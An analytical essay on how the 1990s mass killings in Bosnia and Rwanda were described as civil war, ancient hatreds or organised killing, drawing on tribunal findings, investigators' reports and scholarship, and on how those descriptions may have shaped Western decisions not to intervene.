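# Describing mass violence as civil war or ancient hatreds, and the effect on outside response

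## What happened in Bosnia and Rwanda, and how it was described

Bosnia and Herzegovina, a republic of the former Yugoslavia, and Rwanda, a country in central Africa, suffered mass killing in the 1990s. In Bosnia, about 100,000 people died between 1992 and 1995, and Serb forces drove most non-Serbs out of Serb-held territory. Over about a hundred days in 1994, Hutu extremists who controlled the government, army and party militias killed most of Rwanda's Tutsi minority. The United Nations had peacekeepers in both countries at the time.

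Many officials and journalists abroad described the violence in Bosnia and Rwanda as civil war, or as the latest outbreak of centuries-old ethnic or tribal hatreds. Critics have since argued that this was wrong and that it made it easier for outside governments not to intervene. A sceptic can reply that governments stayed out for their own reasons, mainly cost and risk, and found the description convenient. Choosing between these views requires being clear about what the competing descriptions mean and what happened.

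### Three descriptions

Researchers who study the news call a way of describing an event a frame. Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993) gives the usual definition, that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning easier to notice and remember. By selecting, a speaker can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. Entman's example was American news about foreign civil wars during the cold war. Reporters treated the civil war as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral fault, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

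A speaker's omissions matter as much as his words. Entman borrowed an illustration from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the safer programme was described as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it. Only 22 per cent chose it when told that 400 would die, which is the same outcome. Both of those descriptions are true, but a claim about a war, such as "all sides are doing the same thing", may be false, and an investigator can check it. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced readers.

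Philip Hammond's *When Frames Collide* contrasts an "ethnic war" frame with a "genocide" frame in coverage of Bosnia. The ethnic-war frame combines two descriptions, civil war and ancient hatreds, that should be separated from each other as well as from genocide, because a person can believe that a country is in civil war without believing anything about ancient hatreds.

| | Ancient-hatreds description | Civil-war description | Organised-killing description |
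|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | An old feud has broken out again | Armed sides are fighting for land or power | An authority is killing or expelling civilians |
| Cause | Enmity between peoples | A political and military contest | A campaign planned and directed by identifiable leaders |
| Moral judgement | Nobody in particular is at fault | The sides share the blame | The organisers and those who carry out their orders are to blame |
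| Remedy | Keep a distance, send aid, wait | Mediate, arrange a ceasefire, put peacekeepers between the armies | Protect the victims, stop the perpetrators and punish them |

People combined the ancient-hatreds and civil-war descriptions. Human Rights Watch's *International Responsibility*, part of its 1999 history of the Rwandan genocide, singles out a *New York Times* columnist who wrote, nine days into the killing, of both a "failed state" and a "centuries-old history of tribal warfare". Allan Little, who covered Bosnia for the BBC, remembered a consensus there that the Balkan tribes had always killed each other and that nothing could be done. He thought Western governments liked this view because it "got the Western world off the hook".

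Hammond found British newspapers describing the violence in Bosnia as organised killing, rather than a feud without a culprit, from the first month of the war. In April 1992 the *Guardian* placed the root of the problem in Belgrade, the Serbian capital, and the *Times* called the Serbian offensive "nothing less than the invasion of an independent country". American and German officials were also publicly blaming Serbia that month.

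### Bosnia, 1991 to 1995

Before the war, Muslims, who now mostly call themselves Bosniaks, made up about 44 per cent of Bosnia's population, Serbs 31 per cent and Croats 17 per cent. In much of the country the three groups lived in the same towns. Yugoslavia began to break up in June 1991, when Slovenia and Croatia declared independence, and war followed in both.

- September 1991: the UN Security Council bans arms deliveries to the whole of Yugoslavia. The ban outlasts the fighting in Bosnia.
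- February 1992: the Council creates UNPROFOR, the UN peacekeeping force, for Croatia. In the summer it extends the force to Bosnia, chiefly to protect aid.
- March 1992: Bosnia declares independence after a referendum that most Bosnian Serbs boycott.
- 5 and 6 April 1992: the siege of Sarajevo, the capital, begins. The European Community recognises Bosnia as a state, and the war dates from then.
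- April to August 1992: Serb forces seize towns across northern and eastern Bosnia and hold thousands of non-Serbs in camps. In August foreign reporters get into some of them.
- 1993: Croats and Muslims, until then allies of a sort, fight each other in central Bosnia and Mostar. The Security Council declares Srebrenica and five other places "safe areas".
- March 1994: an American-brokered agreement ends the war between Croats and Muslims.
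- July 1995: the Bosnian Serb Army captures Srebrenica and murders most of the Muslim men and boys it takes there.
- August and September 1995: Croatia's army drives the Serbs out of the Krajina region of Croatia. NATO, the Western military alliance, bombs the Bosnian Serb Army.
- 21 November 1995: the parties reach a peace agreement at Dayton, Ohio.

The arms embargo hurt the Bosnian government more than the Bosnian Serbs. The Bosnian Serb Army grew out of the Yugoslav People's Army, the old federal army, in May 1992 and kept its heavy weapons, while the government had to build a force from much less. The imbalance remained three years later. *The Military Balance in Bosnia* (U.S. Institute of Peace, 1995) reports on a June 1995 meeting where two speakers were still considering what would happen if outside governments kept the embargo, lifted it, or reduced the Serbs' advantage in some other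 way.

There was a real war in Bosnia, and it had more than two sides. The fullest early account comes from the Commission of Experts, which the Security Council set up in October 1992 to examine evidence of war crimes. In its final report, issued in May 1994, the commission described simultaneous fighting between Croat and government forces, government and Serb forces, and Croat and Serb forces (United Nations, 1994). Time magazine called the Croat–Muslim fighting in the spring of 1993 a second theatre of war. It reported that Croats were treating Muslims much as the Serbs had done elsewhere, and that there were reports of Muslim atrocities as well.

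A visitor could also easily have mistaken the war for anarchy. Researchers for the commission counted at least 83 paramilitary groups, according to the United Nations' *Annex Summaries and Conclusions* (1994). Of these, 56 fought on the Serb side, 14 for the Bosnian government and 13 for Croatia. In the early stages most combatants wore no distinctive uniform or badge of rank, and officers moved freely between army and militia. The commission suspected that some of the confusion was deliberate, because a blurred chain of command gave political leaders "a shield of plausible deniability". Serb paramilitaries were operating with the Yugoslav People's Army in 24 of the 39 counties where the researchers had reports of them. Groups supporting the Bosnian government were operating with its army in two counties.

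### What investigators established about Bosnia

The commission defined ethnic cleansing as making an area ethnically uniform by using force or intimidation to remove people of other groups, and concluded that in Bosnia it was "a purposeful policy". The Serb campaign followed a similar course in one district after another. The commission saw signs that superiors had directed the crimes, or at the very least had deliberately failed to prevent and punish them, and did not believe that uncontrollable bands had produced this pattern by coincidence.

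They examined Prijedor, a district in the north-west, most closely, using its Serb-controlled newspaper and 300 to 400 statements by survivors. The newspaper is striking evidence because its writers were proud of what had happened. In April 1993 its writers praised Simo Drljača, whom the Serbian Democratic Party had assigned to build a Serb police force in secret. After six months of this illegal work, he had 1,775 armed people waiting in 13 police stations, and on the night of 29 April 1992 he took over the district in half an hour without a shot.

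Over about the next three months, the new authorities dismissed most non-Serbs from their jobs and collected their weapons. Artillery shelled the village of Hambarine, and then the Kozarac area, home to almost 27,000 people, before infantry and paramilitaries went from house to house. They sent men to camps at the Keraterm tile factory and the Omarska iron mine, where many died from torture, shooting and the conditions. They sent most women and children to a third camp, Trnopolje, and from there into exile by lorry or cattle wagon. The captors singled out politicians, judges, teachers, clergy and business people. Between the 1991 census and a June 1993 count, the district's Muslim population fell from 49,454 to 6,124, while its Serb population rose by nearly 6,000.

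Some fighting did take place in Prijedor, where fewer than 150 armed non-Serbs tried and failed to retake the town on 30 May 1992. But Serb-controlled land surrounded the district, and the commission judged that its non-Serbs posed no real threat. There was so little combat that the camps and deportations are hard to explain as a by-product of it.

The commission found that all the combatant forces had committed grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect civilians and prisoners in war, though "in significantly different degrees". Croat forces had carried out ethnic cleansing against Serbs and Muslims, on a smaller scale than Serb forces. Bosnian government forces had also killed and abused civilians, but less often and, in the commission's view, not as part of a policy of ethnic cleansing. The members admitted that they could not count the violations on each side,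 but they saw "no factual basis" for arguing that the parties were morally equivalent.

The researchers who compiled the annexes could not verify much of what they received. Hammond points out that most of the sources they cited in the part assigning responsibility for ethnic cleansing were news reports, so journalists and investigators may partly have been confirming each other. The Prijedor study is less open to that objection because it relies on accounts from survivors then living in different countries and on the perpetrators' own press.

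American intelligence analysts reached a similar view partly independently. The CIA's *Bosnia* (1994), a secret research paper from that December, estimated that Serb forces had carried out at least 90 per cent of the destruction, displacement and loss of life associated with ethnic cleansing. It relied on refugees' accounts, checked against information from the UN and relief organisations. Refugees from towns as far apart as Prijedor, Brčko and Foča told strikingly similar stories, and Serb authorities had taken over many of the towns at almost the same time. In some places the Serb army razed Muslim villages well after it had won control of the surrounding area.

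After parts of the paper became public in March 1995, Hina, the Croatian news agency, reported that the CIA blamed Serbs for 90 per cent of war crimes, a broader claim than the analysts had made. A Croatian-American lobby group added that the paper debunked the "myth of a civil war". The paper did not show this, because one side can be responsible for nearly all the ethnic cleansing in a country where several armies are fighting. The CIA's unclassified version, *"Ethnic Cleansing" and Atrocities in Bosnia*, from about July 1995, replaces the 90 per cent estimate of responsibility with "the vast majority". It instead gives 90 per cent as the share of non-Serbs in Serb-held territory whom Serb forces had driven out, detained or killed.

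The analysts were more cautious than the commission about who gave the orders. They lacked conclusive evidence that the most senior Bosnian Serb or Serbian leaders had planned the campaign, and they dismissed as spurious some documents that purported to show it. They also had no evidence that Croats had planned or carried out large-scale ethnic cleansing. That assessment now looks too generous, because in 2013 the Yugoslavia tribunal, which the Security Council had set up in The Hague, convicted six wartime Bosnian Croat leaders for their part in a joint plan to remove Muslims from territory they claimed.

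### What the courts found, and how many died

Genocide is a narrower charge than organised killing. Prosecutors must show that the perpetrators intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, and not just to drive it away. Courts decided most of the Bosnian cases on that distinction.

Serb forces murdered between 7,000 and 8,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica, according to UN News' *Srebrenica massacre was genocide, UN tribunal for former Yugoslavia confirms*. Courts have ruled that the massacre was genocide. The leading case, at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), concerned Radislav Krstić, deputy commander of the Serb army corps in the area. The ICTY's *Appeals Chamber Judgement in the Case the Prosecutor v. Radislav Krstic* (2004) reports that the appeal judges unanimously held in April 2004 that the massacre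 was genocide. By four votes to one, they treated Krstić as someone who had aided the crime rather than as a principal perpetrator, and cut his sentence from 46 years to 35. SENSE, a news agency that covered the court, noted that this was the tribunal's first final judgment of genocide in ten years of work.

International courts did not find genocide in Bosnia outside Srebrenica. In March 2016 the tribunal convicted Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serbs' wartime political leader, of genocide at Srebrenica, and of crimes against humanity for a joint plan to remove Muslims and Croats permanently from territory the Serbs claimed. The verdict settled much of what the CIA had left open about the Bosnian Serb leadership. But the judges acquitted him of genocide in seven districts in 1992, including Prijedor, because they were not satisfied that the perpetrators had meant to destroy the groups as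 such. The commission had predicted in 1994 that a court would probably call the events in Prijedor genocide. Prosecutors brought that charge in several cases, but the tribunal never convicted anyone of genocide there. In 2003 it acquitted the district's wartime mayor, Milomir Stakić, of genocide but convicted him of extermination and persecution. In 2017 it convicted Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb Army's commander, of genocide at Srebrenica but not in Prijedor. In 1997 a German court, using a broader interpretation of the intent to destroy, convicted Nikola Jorgić, a Bosnian Serb paramilitary leader, of genocide near the town of Doboj.

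The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, ruled on Serbia's responsibility in February 2007. Its judges agreed that Srebrenica was genocide and that the other killings, though massive, had not been shown to be. They held that Serbia had neither committed the genocide nor been an accomplice in it, but had broken its duty to prevent it and to punish those responsible. "Civil war" was still, strictly speaking, a doubtful description of the conflict. In the Duško Tadić case in 1999, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges had ruled that it was international because Belgrade had overall control of the Bosnian Serb Army.

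For years the usual figure for the dead in Bosnia was 200,000 or more, based on wartime estimates. Researchers later compiled names and arrived at lower totals. The Research and Documentation Center in Sarajevo, under Mirsad Tokača, listed about 96,000 people, and demographers at the tribunal estimated about 105,000. The lower totals do not weaken the finding that the killing was organised. About three in five of the people on the Sarajevo list were soldiers, as one would expect in a war. Of the civilians, about four in five were Bosniaks.

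### Rwanda, 1990 to 1994

Tutsi made up about 15 per cent of Rwanda's 7.2 million people in 1994, and most of the rest were Hutu. Hutu politicians had ruled since independence, and many Tutsi families had lived in exile since earlier rounds of killing.

- October 1990: the RPF, the Rwandan Patriotic Front, invades from Uganda. Most of its soldiers are Tutsi exiles.
- 4 August 1993: the government and the RPF sign a peace agreement at Arusha, in Tanzania. They agree to share power and merge their armies.
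- 5 October 1993: the Security Council creates UNAMIR, a peacekeeping mission, to help carry out the agreement.
- 6 April 1994: attackers shoot down the plane carrying President Juvénal Habyarimana. Within half an hour soldiers, police and militiamen are setting up roadblocks in Kigali, the capital, and the killing begins.
- By 8 April: the RPF has resumed the war.
- 21 April: the Security Council withdraws most of the peacekeepers.
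- 4 July: the RPF takes Kigali. Within weeks the defeated government has fled to Zaire, and the RPF dominates a new one.

About 800,000 people died in about 100 days, according to an independent inquiry commissioned by the United Nations in 1999 and led by Ingvar Carlsson, a former Swedish prime minister. The number is an estimate and is not based on a register of names like the Bosnian one. Human Rights Watch (1995) gave a range of half a million to a million in its annual *World Report*. Most of the victims were Tutsi. The killers also hunted down Hutu who opposed them, beginning with the prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana.

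There is strong evidence that the killing was organised. Hutu leaders who rejected the Arusha agreement had recruited party militias, which the army trained and armed, and a radio station owned by members of the president's circle named people as targets. In the capital, some 1,500 to 2,000 elite soldiers and about 2,000 militiamen did most of the killing at first. Elsewhere, local officials usually took charge. Witnesses in several places told Human Rights Watch that the killers arrived under officials' direction at eight in the morning, stopped at four, and came back the next day. In Butare, in the south, local people largely refused to kill their neighbours until militiamen and members of the Presidential Guard came in from outside, after which many had to kill or be killed. Hatred may still have played a part, and scholars argue about how much it explains, but killers who kept regular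 hours under a local official's direction were not a mob.

Human Rights Watch wrote that the campaign had been planned for months. The Rwanda tribunal was more cautious. In December 2008 it convicted Théoneste Bagosora, a senior official in the defence ministry, of genocide, but acquitted him and three other officers of conspiring to commit it before 6 April, because the preparations the prosecution had proved might also have been for war with the RPF. The courts have firmly established that the authorities directed the killing once it began, but it is less certain how far back a settled plan of extermination goes.

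There is no doubt that a genocide took place in Rwanda. In September 1998 the Rwanda tribunal convicted Jean-Paul Akayesu, the mayor of Taba commune, in the first genocide judgment by an international court. The judges considered whether the massacres were simply part of the war between the army and the RPF. They concluded that the genocide had taken place alongside the war, and that its organisers had used the fighting as a pretext for propaganda against Tutsi in general. In June 2006, in the case of the politician Édouard Karemera and two others, the appeal judges ruled that the genocide against the Tutsi was a fact of common knowledge, which prosecutors no longer had to prove at each trial. They ruled that the existence of an internal armed conflict in Rwanda in 1994 was also common knowledge.

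"Civil war" described only part of what happened in Rwanda. The RPF was a real army, and it also killed civilians. Human Rights Watch found that RPF troops executed hundreds of unresisting people as they advanced, in groups of several dozen to several hundred, and summarily killed at least hundreds more whom they accused of taking part in the genocide. A diplomat who spoke of two armies at war, both of which had killed civilians, was correct but left out most of the killing, which took place at roadblocks and in churches, usually far from any fighting between the armies.

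The omission mattered because the war and the massacres called for different remedies. In an ordinary civil war, a ceasefire usually saves lives. In Rwanda, the organisers of the massacres refused to stop them without a ceasefire, and the RPF would not accept a ceasefire until the massacres ended. At the end of April, some 100,000 Tutsi were still alive and waiting for rescue. A ceasefire alone would then have left many of them in territory the killers controlled.

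## How an explanation of violence can make inaction look prudent

Anyone deciding whether to intervene in a massacre has to guess whether intervention would work, and the guess depends partly on what they think caused the violence. People who blamed ancient hatreds usually guessed that it would fail. The writers who popularised this thesis in 1993 drew that conclusion less consistently than many of their readers, and two of the best known were willing to see outside governments use force.

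### The thesis in its own texts

Critics most often blame the ancient hatreds thesis on Robert Kaplan's *Balkan Ghosts* (1993). Kaplan, an American journalist, based the book on his travels in the 1980s. In the prologue he meets Ismail, a twenty-six-year-old Albanian, in a nightclub in the Kosovo town of Peć. Ismail blames the Serbs for the rats in his house. He also tells Kaplan about Serbs who threw children into the air and caught them on knives in front of their mothers during the Second World War, which ended before he was born.

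Kaplan believed that inherited memories like Ismail's drove events. In *The Banality of "Ethnic War"*, John Mueller (2000) quotes him calling the Balkans "a region of pure memory" and saying that communism had kept its history on hold for forty-five years, which had "a kind of multiplier effect for violence". But *Balkan Ghosts* contains little about Bosnia. Kaplan finished it in 1990, before the wars, and only four of its seventeen chapters deal specifically with the former Yugoslavia. He treated the Bosnian conflict mainly as an extension of the quarrel between Serbs and Croats.

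After reports that the book had helped to dissuade President Clinton from intervening, Kaplan objected in a 1996 foreword. He had publicly argued since early 1993 for military action to support the Bosnians, possibly with American ground troops, and he thought this was consistent with his account of ethnic rivalry. He wrote that a history of rivalry does not by itself kill hundreds of thousands of people, and that in Bosnia it also took the power vacuum left by Western confusion and inaction. Many readers evidently came away with a different impression. In *Robert D. Kaplan*, an episode of his podcast about Yugoslavia, Korchnak quotes Richard Holbrooke, the American diplomat who negotiated the Dayton agreement, as saying that the book created "the sense that nothing could be done by outsiders".

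In 1913 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace sent investigators to report on two recent Balkan wars. It reissued their report eighty years later as *Other Balkan Wars*, with a new introduction by George Kennan (1993), a retired American diplomat and historian. The New York Review of Books also printed the introduction. Kennan thought aggressive nationalism had driven both the old wars and the new ones, but that this nationalism drew on "deeper traits of character inherited, presumably, from a distant tribal past". He offered no evidence for this inheritance. He wrote that centuries of Turkish rule and earlier influences had left "a salient of non-European civilization" in south-eastern Europe.

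He called it idle to compare who had committed the most atrocities, and doubted that the other peoples would have behaved better than the Serbs if they had been the strongest. He also thought no country should try to occupy the region. But a few pages later he accused the Serbs of flouting their obligations to the United Nations, and said the other parties had done so to a far lesser degree. He concluded that a settlement would probably require outside force, and that the European states in particular had to be ready to use it.

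Governments told the 1913 investigators that armed bands had committed the atrocities without orders. The investigators thought this a lame excuse, because regular commanders had tolerated the bands and sometimes encouraged them. The commanders' role is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on inherited character, and Kennan himself remarked on the resemblance to 1993.

Samuel Huntington, a political scientist at Harvard, saw the Bosnian war as a conflict between three civilisations and thought the West should not have intervened, according to *Past as Preface* (Hansen 2000). Lene Hansen, a Danish scholar of international relations, compared his view with Kennan's, with the 1913 report and with a second Carnegie commission's report on the Bosnian war. All four used the idea of civilisation, but the other three differed from Huntington's view on what Balkan civilisation was and what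 the West should do. She concluded that choosing between "civilizational continuity" and "Western neglect" as explanations takes political and moral interpretation as well as historical fact. That seems right about how much outsiders owed to Bosnia, but less convincing about who emptied Prijedor of its Muslims, which investigators were able to establish.

Hansen also divides the Western debate over Bosnia into two basic discourses, or shared ways of talking that define who the parties are and what others owe them. In the "Balkan" discourse, the case for intervention depends on whether the West has strategic interests at stake. In the "Genocide" discourse, Serb forces are committing genocide against the Bosnians, and the West should stop them or put right what they have done. She found that some versions of the Balkan discourse led to extensive intervention, while people who spoke of genocide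 did not always want Western ground troops. People using either discourse had to deal with doubts about what was militarily feasible.

### From "centuries of hatred" to "nothing can be done"

In *Discourses of War*, Crawford and Lipschutz (1994) traced how Western governments changed their explanation of the Yugoslav wars. When fighting broke out in June 1991, most Western officials called it a civil war, so the European Community tried to mediate and keep Yugoslavia together. Some members also had domestic reasons to oppose a breakup. Four senior Community officials told Crawford and Lipschutz in 1993 that Spain's foreign minister had been the most vocal opponent of self-determination. Spain faced claims from Catalonia at the time, and France and Belgium also had regions that wanted more independence.

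Germany argued instead that Serbia was attacking new states with a right to independence. It threatened to recognise Croatia and Slovenia alone, and on 16 December 1991 the Community agreed to recognise both, with conditions, and blamed Serbia for the war. Ancient hatreds played no part in the early discussions, but officials began to speak of them as their peace plans failed. By 1994 the prevailing view, as Crawford and Lipschutz summarised it, was that "centuries of hatred" had compounded Serbian aggression, and the policy conclusion was that "nothing can be done".

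Crawford and Lipschutz go too far in arguing that politics in Western capitals, not events on the battlefield, changed the explanation of the violence. Between June and December 1991 the Yugoslav army attacked Dubrovnik and captured Vukovar, which gave governments a reason to blame Serbia whatever Germany wanted. Crawford and Lipschutz are also vague about when the ancient-hatreds explanation took over, placing it after the recognition of Croatia in one passage and, in another, after the failure of the Vance-Owen plan to divide Bosnia into provinces, more than a year later. The date matters because an explanation that became popular after governments had decided to do little cannot have caused the original decision.

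Crawford and Lipschutz's history does show that blaming an aggressor was not enough to produce a forceful response. Governments officially held Serbia responsible from the end of 1991, but for the next two and a half years the only collective measure they could point to was an embargo, which they call porous. They explain this partly by a second belief, that peace in Europe was "divisible". During the cold war, a small war could have drawn in the superpowers. By 1992, officials thought that a Balkan war would stay in the Balkans and that refugees were a domestic problem, not a security threat.

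### The reasoning in four steps

A threat works only on someone who can comply with it, so blaming whole peoples for violence can make staying out look sensible. Outsiders can threaten a leader who has ordered the killing, destroy his artillery or offer him a deal, but they have nobody to deter if whole peoples are the cause. Mueller uses Pearl Harbor to show how people confuse the two. People who say that "the Japanese" attacked it mean some of Japan's armed forces, acting on their government's orders, but people who said that "the Serbs" were fighting "the Croats" often seemed to mean everyone. Gallagher (1999), in *Western Responses to the Crisis of Balkan Post-Communism*, adds that Western governments long regarded Slobodan Milošević, Serbia's president, and Radovan Karadžić as typical of the region's political culture, which implied that there was little point in removing them because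 similar leaders would take their place. Some two and a half years into the Yugoslav wars, a writer in The New York Review of Books thought that most outsiders had privately concluded that all the parties were insane, and few people would try to deter parties they saw that way.

If the hatred is mutual, all sides share the blame for the results, no matter who is winning. Crawford and Lipschutz describe the inference that intervention on behalf of a victim is then "neither warranted nor feasible". Neutrality therefore seems decent as well as safe. But neutral measures can have very unequal effects, as the arms embargo did in Bosnia.

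Describing a war as an old feud also implies that it will continue. A policy brief from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, described Bosnia as a place where factions had collided several centuries ago and fought intermittently ever since, and warned that Macedonia could go the same way. Someone who believes this will expect any ceasefire to break down and any peacekeeping force to stay for decades, so intervention looks less likely to succeed and more expensive. An essay on Rwanda for E-International Relations attributes the same effect to the word "tribal". According to the essay, people fit new information to what they already believe about Africa, and a war they think of as tribal seems hopeless to them before they know much about it. The essay covers only one case, so it can show how this might happen but not how often it does.

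The remaining options are to mediate, deliver aid and stop the war from spreading. Those were the main aims of Western policy in Bosnia until 1995. "Inaction" is a loose word for that policy, which involved thousands of peacekeepers, some of whom died. Gallagher complains that mediators gave ethnic hardliners legitimacy by consulting them far more often than moderates. Serbian opposition politicians were still bitter in 1996 that Lord Owen, the European negotiator, had met only Milošević on his visits to Belgrade.

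A person can accept part of this argument and reject the rest, as Kaplan did when he accepted the ancient-hatreds description but not the case for inaction. Someone who believes only the civil-war description might favour neutrality but still be hopeful, because many civil wars end in a compromise. Crawford and Lipschutz note that outsiders can often contain civil wars if they are willing to spend money and political effort. The hopelessness comes from the ancient-hatreds description, but the inference from hatred to hopelessness is weak, because a gunner who hates the town he is shelling may still stop when his commander tells him to.

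### An illustrative calculation

Whether acting looks worthwhile can depend on the forecast of success, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government values stopping the killing at 100 and counts the burden of acting as 30, whether or not it succeeds. If *p* is the chance of success, the expected value of acting is 100 × *p* − 30.

- If officials put the chance of success at 0.6, acting is worth 60 − 30 = +30, and they should act.
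- If they put it at 0.2, acting is worth 20 − 30 = −10, and they should not.

The government cares just as much about the victims in both cases and faces the same cost. Only its estimate has changed, and it decides against acting once that estimate drops below 0.3. So an official who sincerely wants the killing to stop can make the calculation honestly and still decline to act.

The ancient-hatreds description can change the other numbers too. If officials expect an occupation without end and raise their cost estimate from 30 to 70, even a 0.6 chance of success gives −10. If they think the victims are partly to blame and value their rescue at only 40, a 0.6 chance at the original cost of 30 gives −6.

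A low estimate can also be correct. The killers may have a strong army, the country may be hard to reach, or the only troops on offer may be too few and too lightly armed. A failed intervention may make things worse, which the sum above leaves out. Describing the violence as organised killing does not always favour action either, since an official who learns that a disciplined army is behind the massacres might reasonably lower his estimate. Whether high or low, a useful estimate would take account of how many armed men there are, who commands them, what weapons they have and whether they would stand and fight. Someone who relies on ancient hatreds as the explanation can arrive at 0.2 without knowing any of this.

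### How well the thesis stands up

The claim that the hatreds were ancient is the easiest part of the explanation to refute. Jeffrey Kuhner, a history student who had been in Croatia when the war began, reviewed *Balkan Ghosts* in *The New Barbarism* (1993). He argued that the violence in Bosnia in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries had mostly been between serfs and landowners, and thought a full-blown dispute between Serbs and Croats developed only after 1918, when they first shared a state. Crawford and Lipschutz trace the dispute to the last decades of Austria-Hungary, and date the real bloodshed to the Second World War, when the Ustasha, the Croatian fascists whom Nazi Germany had put in power, killed hundreds of thousands of people.

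They also find the popular version circular. Its supporters said communism had suppressed the hatreds, and their evidence was that fighting broke out when communism ended.

In partial answer, Kaplan granted that Bosnia's communities had lived in peace for much of their history, but thought the peace had often been precarious. He cited a story by the Yugoslav novelist Ivo Andrić about the hatred hidden beneath Bosnian affection, and pointed to the killing of 1941 to 1945. He wrote that other Bosnians, not Martians or President Clinton, had killed the Bosnians. This is a fair objection to anyone who describes pre-war Bosnia as an idyll. But many Bosnians in 1992 could remember the Second World War, and a fear that people learned from experience or from their parents can be explained without ancient hatreds. Any politician who wanted to could also use that fear.

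Outsiders who blamed ancient hatreds were often repeating the defence used by the organisers of the violence. Michael Ignatieff wrote in *Blood and Belonging*, "As Balkan nationalists tell it, their history is their fate." In 1994 the foreign minister of the government then directing the genocide in Rwanda told the United Nations that the hatred there had been "forged over four centuries" (quoted in an essay for E-International Relations).

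Mueller tested a different part of the thesis, the claim that mass hatred caused the killing. In a poll across Yugoslavia in the summer and autumn of 1990, 61 per cent of respondents completely disagreed that every Yugoslav nation should have its own state, and only 16 per cent completely agreed. Nationalists won elections that year, but with help from the voting rules. In Croatia, Franjo Tudjman's party won 69 per cent of the seats with 42 per cent of the vote. When war came, only half of Serbia's reservists obeyed the call-up, and only 15 per cent did in Belgrade. At least 150,000 young men emigrated or went into hiding.

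Mueller concluded that politicians had turned to criminals and football hooligans because ordinary men would not fight. In Višegrad, a town in eastern Bosnia, a local man, Milan Lukić, and about fifteen armed companions drove out 14,500 Muslims. The paramilitary leader Željko Ražnatović, known as Arkan, had a core of about 200 men. One Serbian journalist estimated that common criminals made up four-fifths of the semi-independent Serb units and fanatical nationalists the rest.

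Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a person can oppose breaking up Yugoslavia and still dislike his neighbours, and a man who dodges the draft may simply not want to die. But if hatred had been as widespread and deep as the thesis requires, Serbia should not have had so much trouble finding soldiers.

Rwanda is a harder case for Mueller, because so many more people took part. He suggested that about 50,000 committed killers, or about 2 per cent of Hutu males over thirteen, would have been enough. If each killed one person a week for a hundred days, they would account for more than 700,000 deaths. He allowed that as many as 200,000 people might have taken part, which is still under 9 per cent. The arithmetic shows that 50,000 people could have carried out the killing, but the actual number may have been higher.

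In 2002 the political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 convicted killers who had confessed, choosing them at random in fifteen Rwandan prisons. Most said they had joined in because other Hutu pressed or threatened them, or because the war and the president's death had made them afraid of the RPF. Few cited a long-standing hatred of Tutsi, and most said they had been on good terms with their Tutsi neighbours. Prisoners have a motive for saying so, although these men had already admitted to the crime. Straus estimated that 175,000 to 210,000 people had taken part, or 14 to 17 per cent of adult Hutu men. Mueller's lower figure therefore looks much too low, but Straus's interviews support his account of motive.

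V. P. Gagnon, another political scientist, put more of the responsibility on leaders. In his account, Serbia's ruling elite provoked conflict along ethnic lines to silence reformers who were threatening its power. Voting results give his account some support. Less than a quarter of the Serbs in Croatia voted for their nationalist party in 1990, and in 1992 many Serbs in parts of Bosnia outside nationalist control voted for independence.

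But elites are only part of the explanation. Fearon and Laitin (2000), in *Violence and the Social Construction of Ethnic Identity*, found that ordinary people also draw ethnic boundaries and enforce them violently. Some are unhappy that members of their group are assimilating, while others are marginal members who want to prove they belong. A person who rejects the ancient-hatreds explanation can still replace it with a poor one. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books agreed with the journalist Peter Maass that the ancient-hatreds thesis was wrong, but thought Maass's comparison of Serb nationalism with 1930s Germany "equally superficial".

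The forecasts have a mixed record. In 1991 Kaplan wrote that Macedonia was "once again poised to erupt". It got through the 1990s without a war, which Mueller credits to leaders who looked for accommodation. An Albanian insurgency there in 2001 did last several months, however. Mueller argued in hindsight that because thugs did most of the killing, a large and disciplined police force could have stopped it fairly easily. He pointed out that the Croatian army took one Serb-held area in thirty-two hours in May 1995, and most of the rest in a few days that August. In Kigali, UN peacekeepers saved several thousand people in a stadium by forbidding the murder squads to enter.

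This is probably too optimistic. Serb paramilitaries often had a regular army beside them, and Mueller himself treats that army's massacre at Srebrenica as a partial exception. The Croats who won in 1995 had spent years building an army, with advice from retired American generals. His evidence supports a much higher estimate of the chance of success than most governments used, but he has not shown that success would have been easy.

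### Fear and separation, a weaker version

Some scholars shared the pessimism about reconciliation without relying on ancient hatreds. Chaim Kaufmann argued in 1996 that fear was reason enough for it. Once a war starts along ethnic lines, people cannot tell which neighbours are dangerous, and whatever one community does to protect itself alarms the other. Mixed towns and isolated villages make this worse because they are easy to attack and hard to defend. A person cannot opt out by being tolerant because identity, as Kaufmann wrote in a passage that Mueller quotes, "is often imposed by the opposing group", and above all by its most murderous members. Kaufmann thought that the fear would outlast the fighting, and that lasting peace usually meant separating the populations into areas they could defend. Mueller agrees that identity is often imposed in this way but disagrees with Kaufmann's conclusion.

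John Mearsheimer and Robert Pape proposed partition for Bosnia in 1993. In Crawford and Lipschutz's summary, Mearsheimer believed that Serbs, Croats and Bosnian Muslims would never get along, and that it was better to separate them, arm them and let a balance of power keep the peace. Partition requires action, because someone has to draw the lines, move people across them safely and make the strongest side accept less than it has taken.

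The main objection to partition is that it rewards the people who began the expulsions. Gallagher noticed that Western leaders at times shared the militant nationalists' belief that only force and population transfers could settle the conflict, and differed mainly in regretting this. The timing also weakens partition as an argument for having stayed out at the start. In April 1992 much of Bosnia was still mixed, and stopping the men who were causing the fear might have kept it mixed. By 1995 those men had driven most non-Serbs out of Serb-held land, and the survivors had good reason not to return. Kaufmann's argument was much stronger by then, partly because nobody had stopped the campaign earlier.

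### Three readings, and what each predicts

Officials may have believed the thesis even though it was weak, but the description and the inaction could be connected in several ways. The description may cause the inaction, because officials who believe that the violence is ancient and mutual expect to fail and so stay out. Officials may instead decide to stay out because of the cost or the risk, and then choose the account of the war that makes this sound reasonable. Or a third factor may produce both. A government with few interests in a country may know little about it, fall back on stereotypes, and also be unwilling to risk soldiers there.

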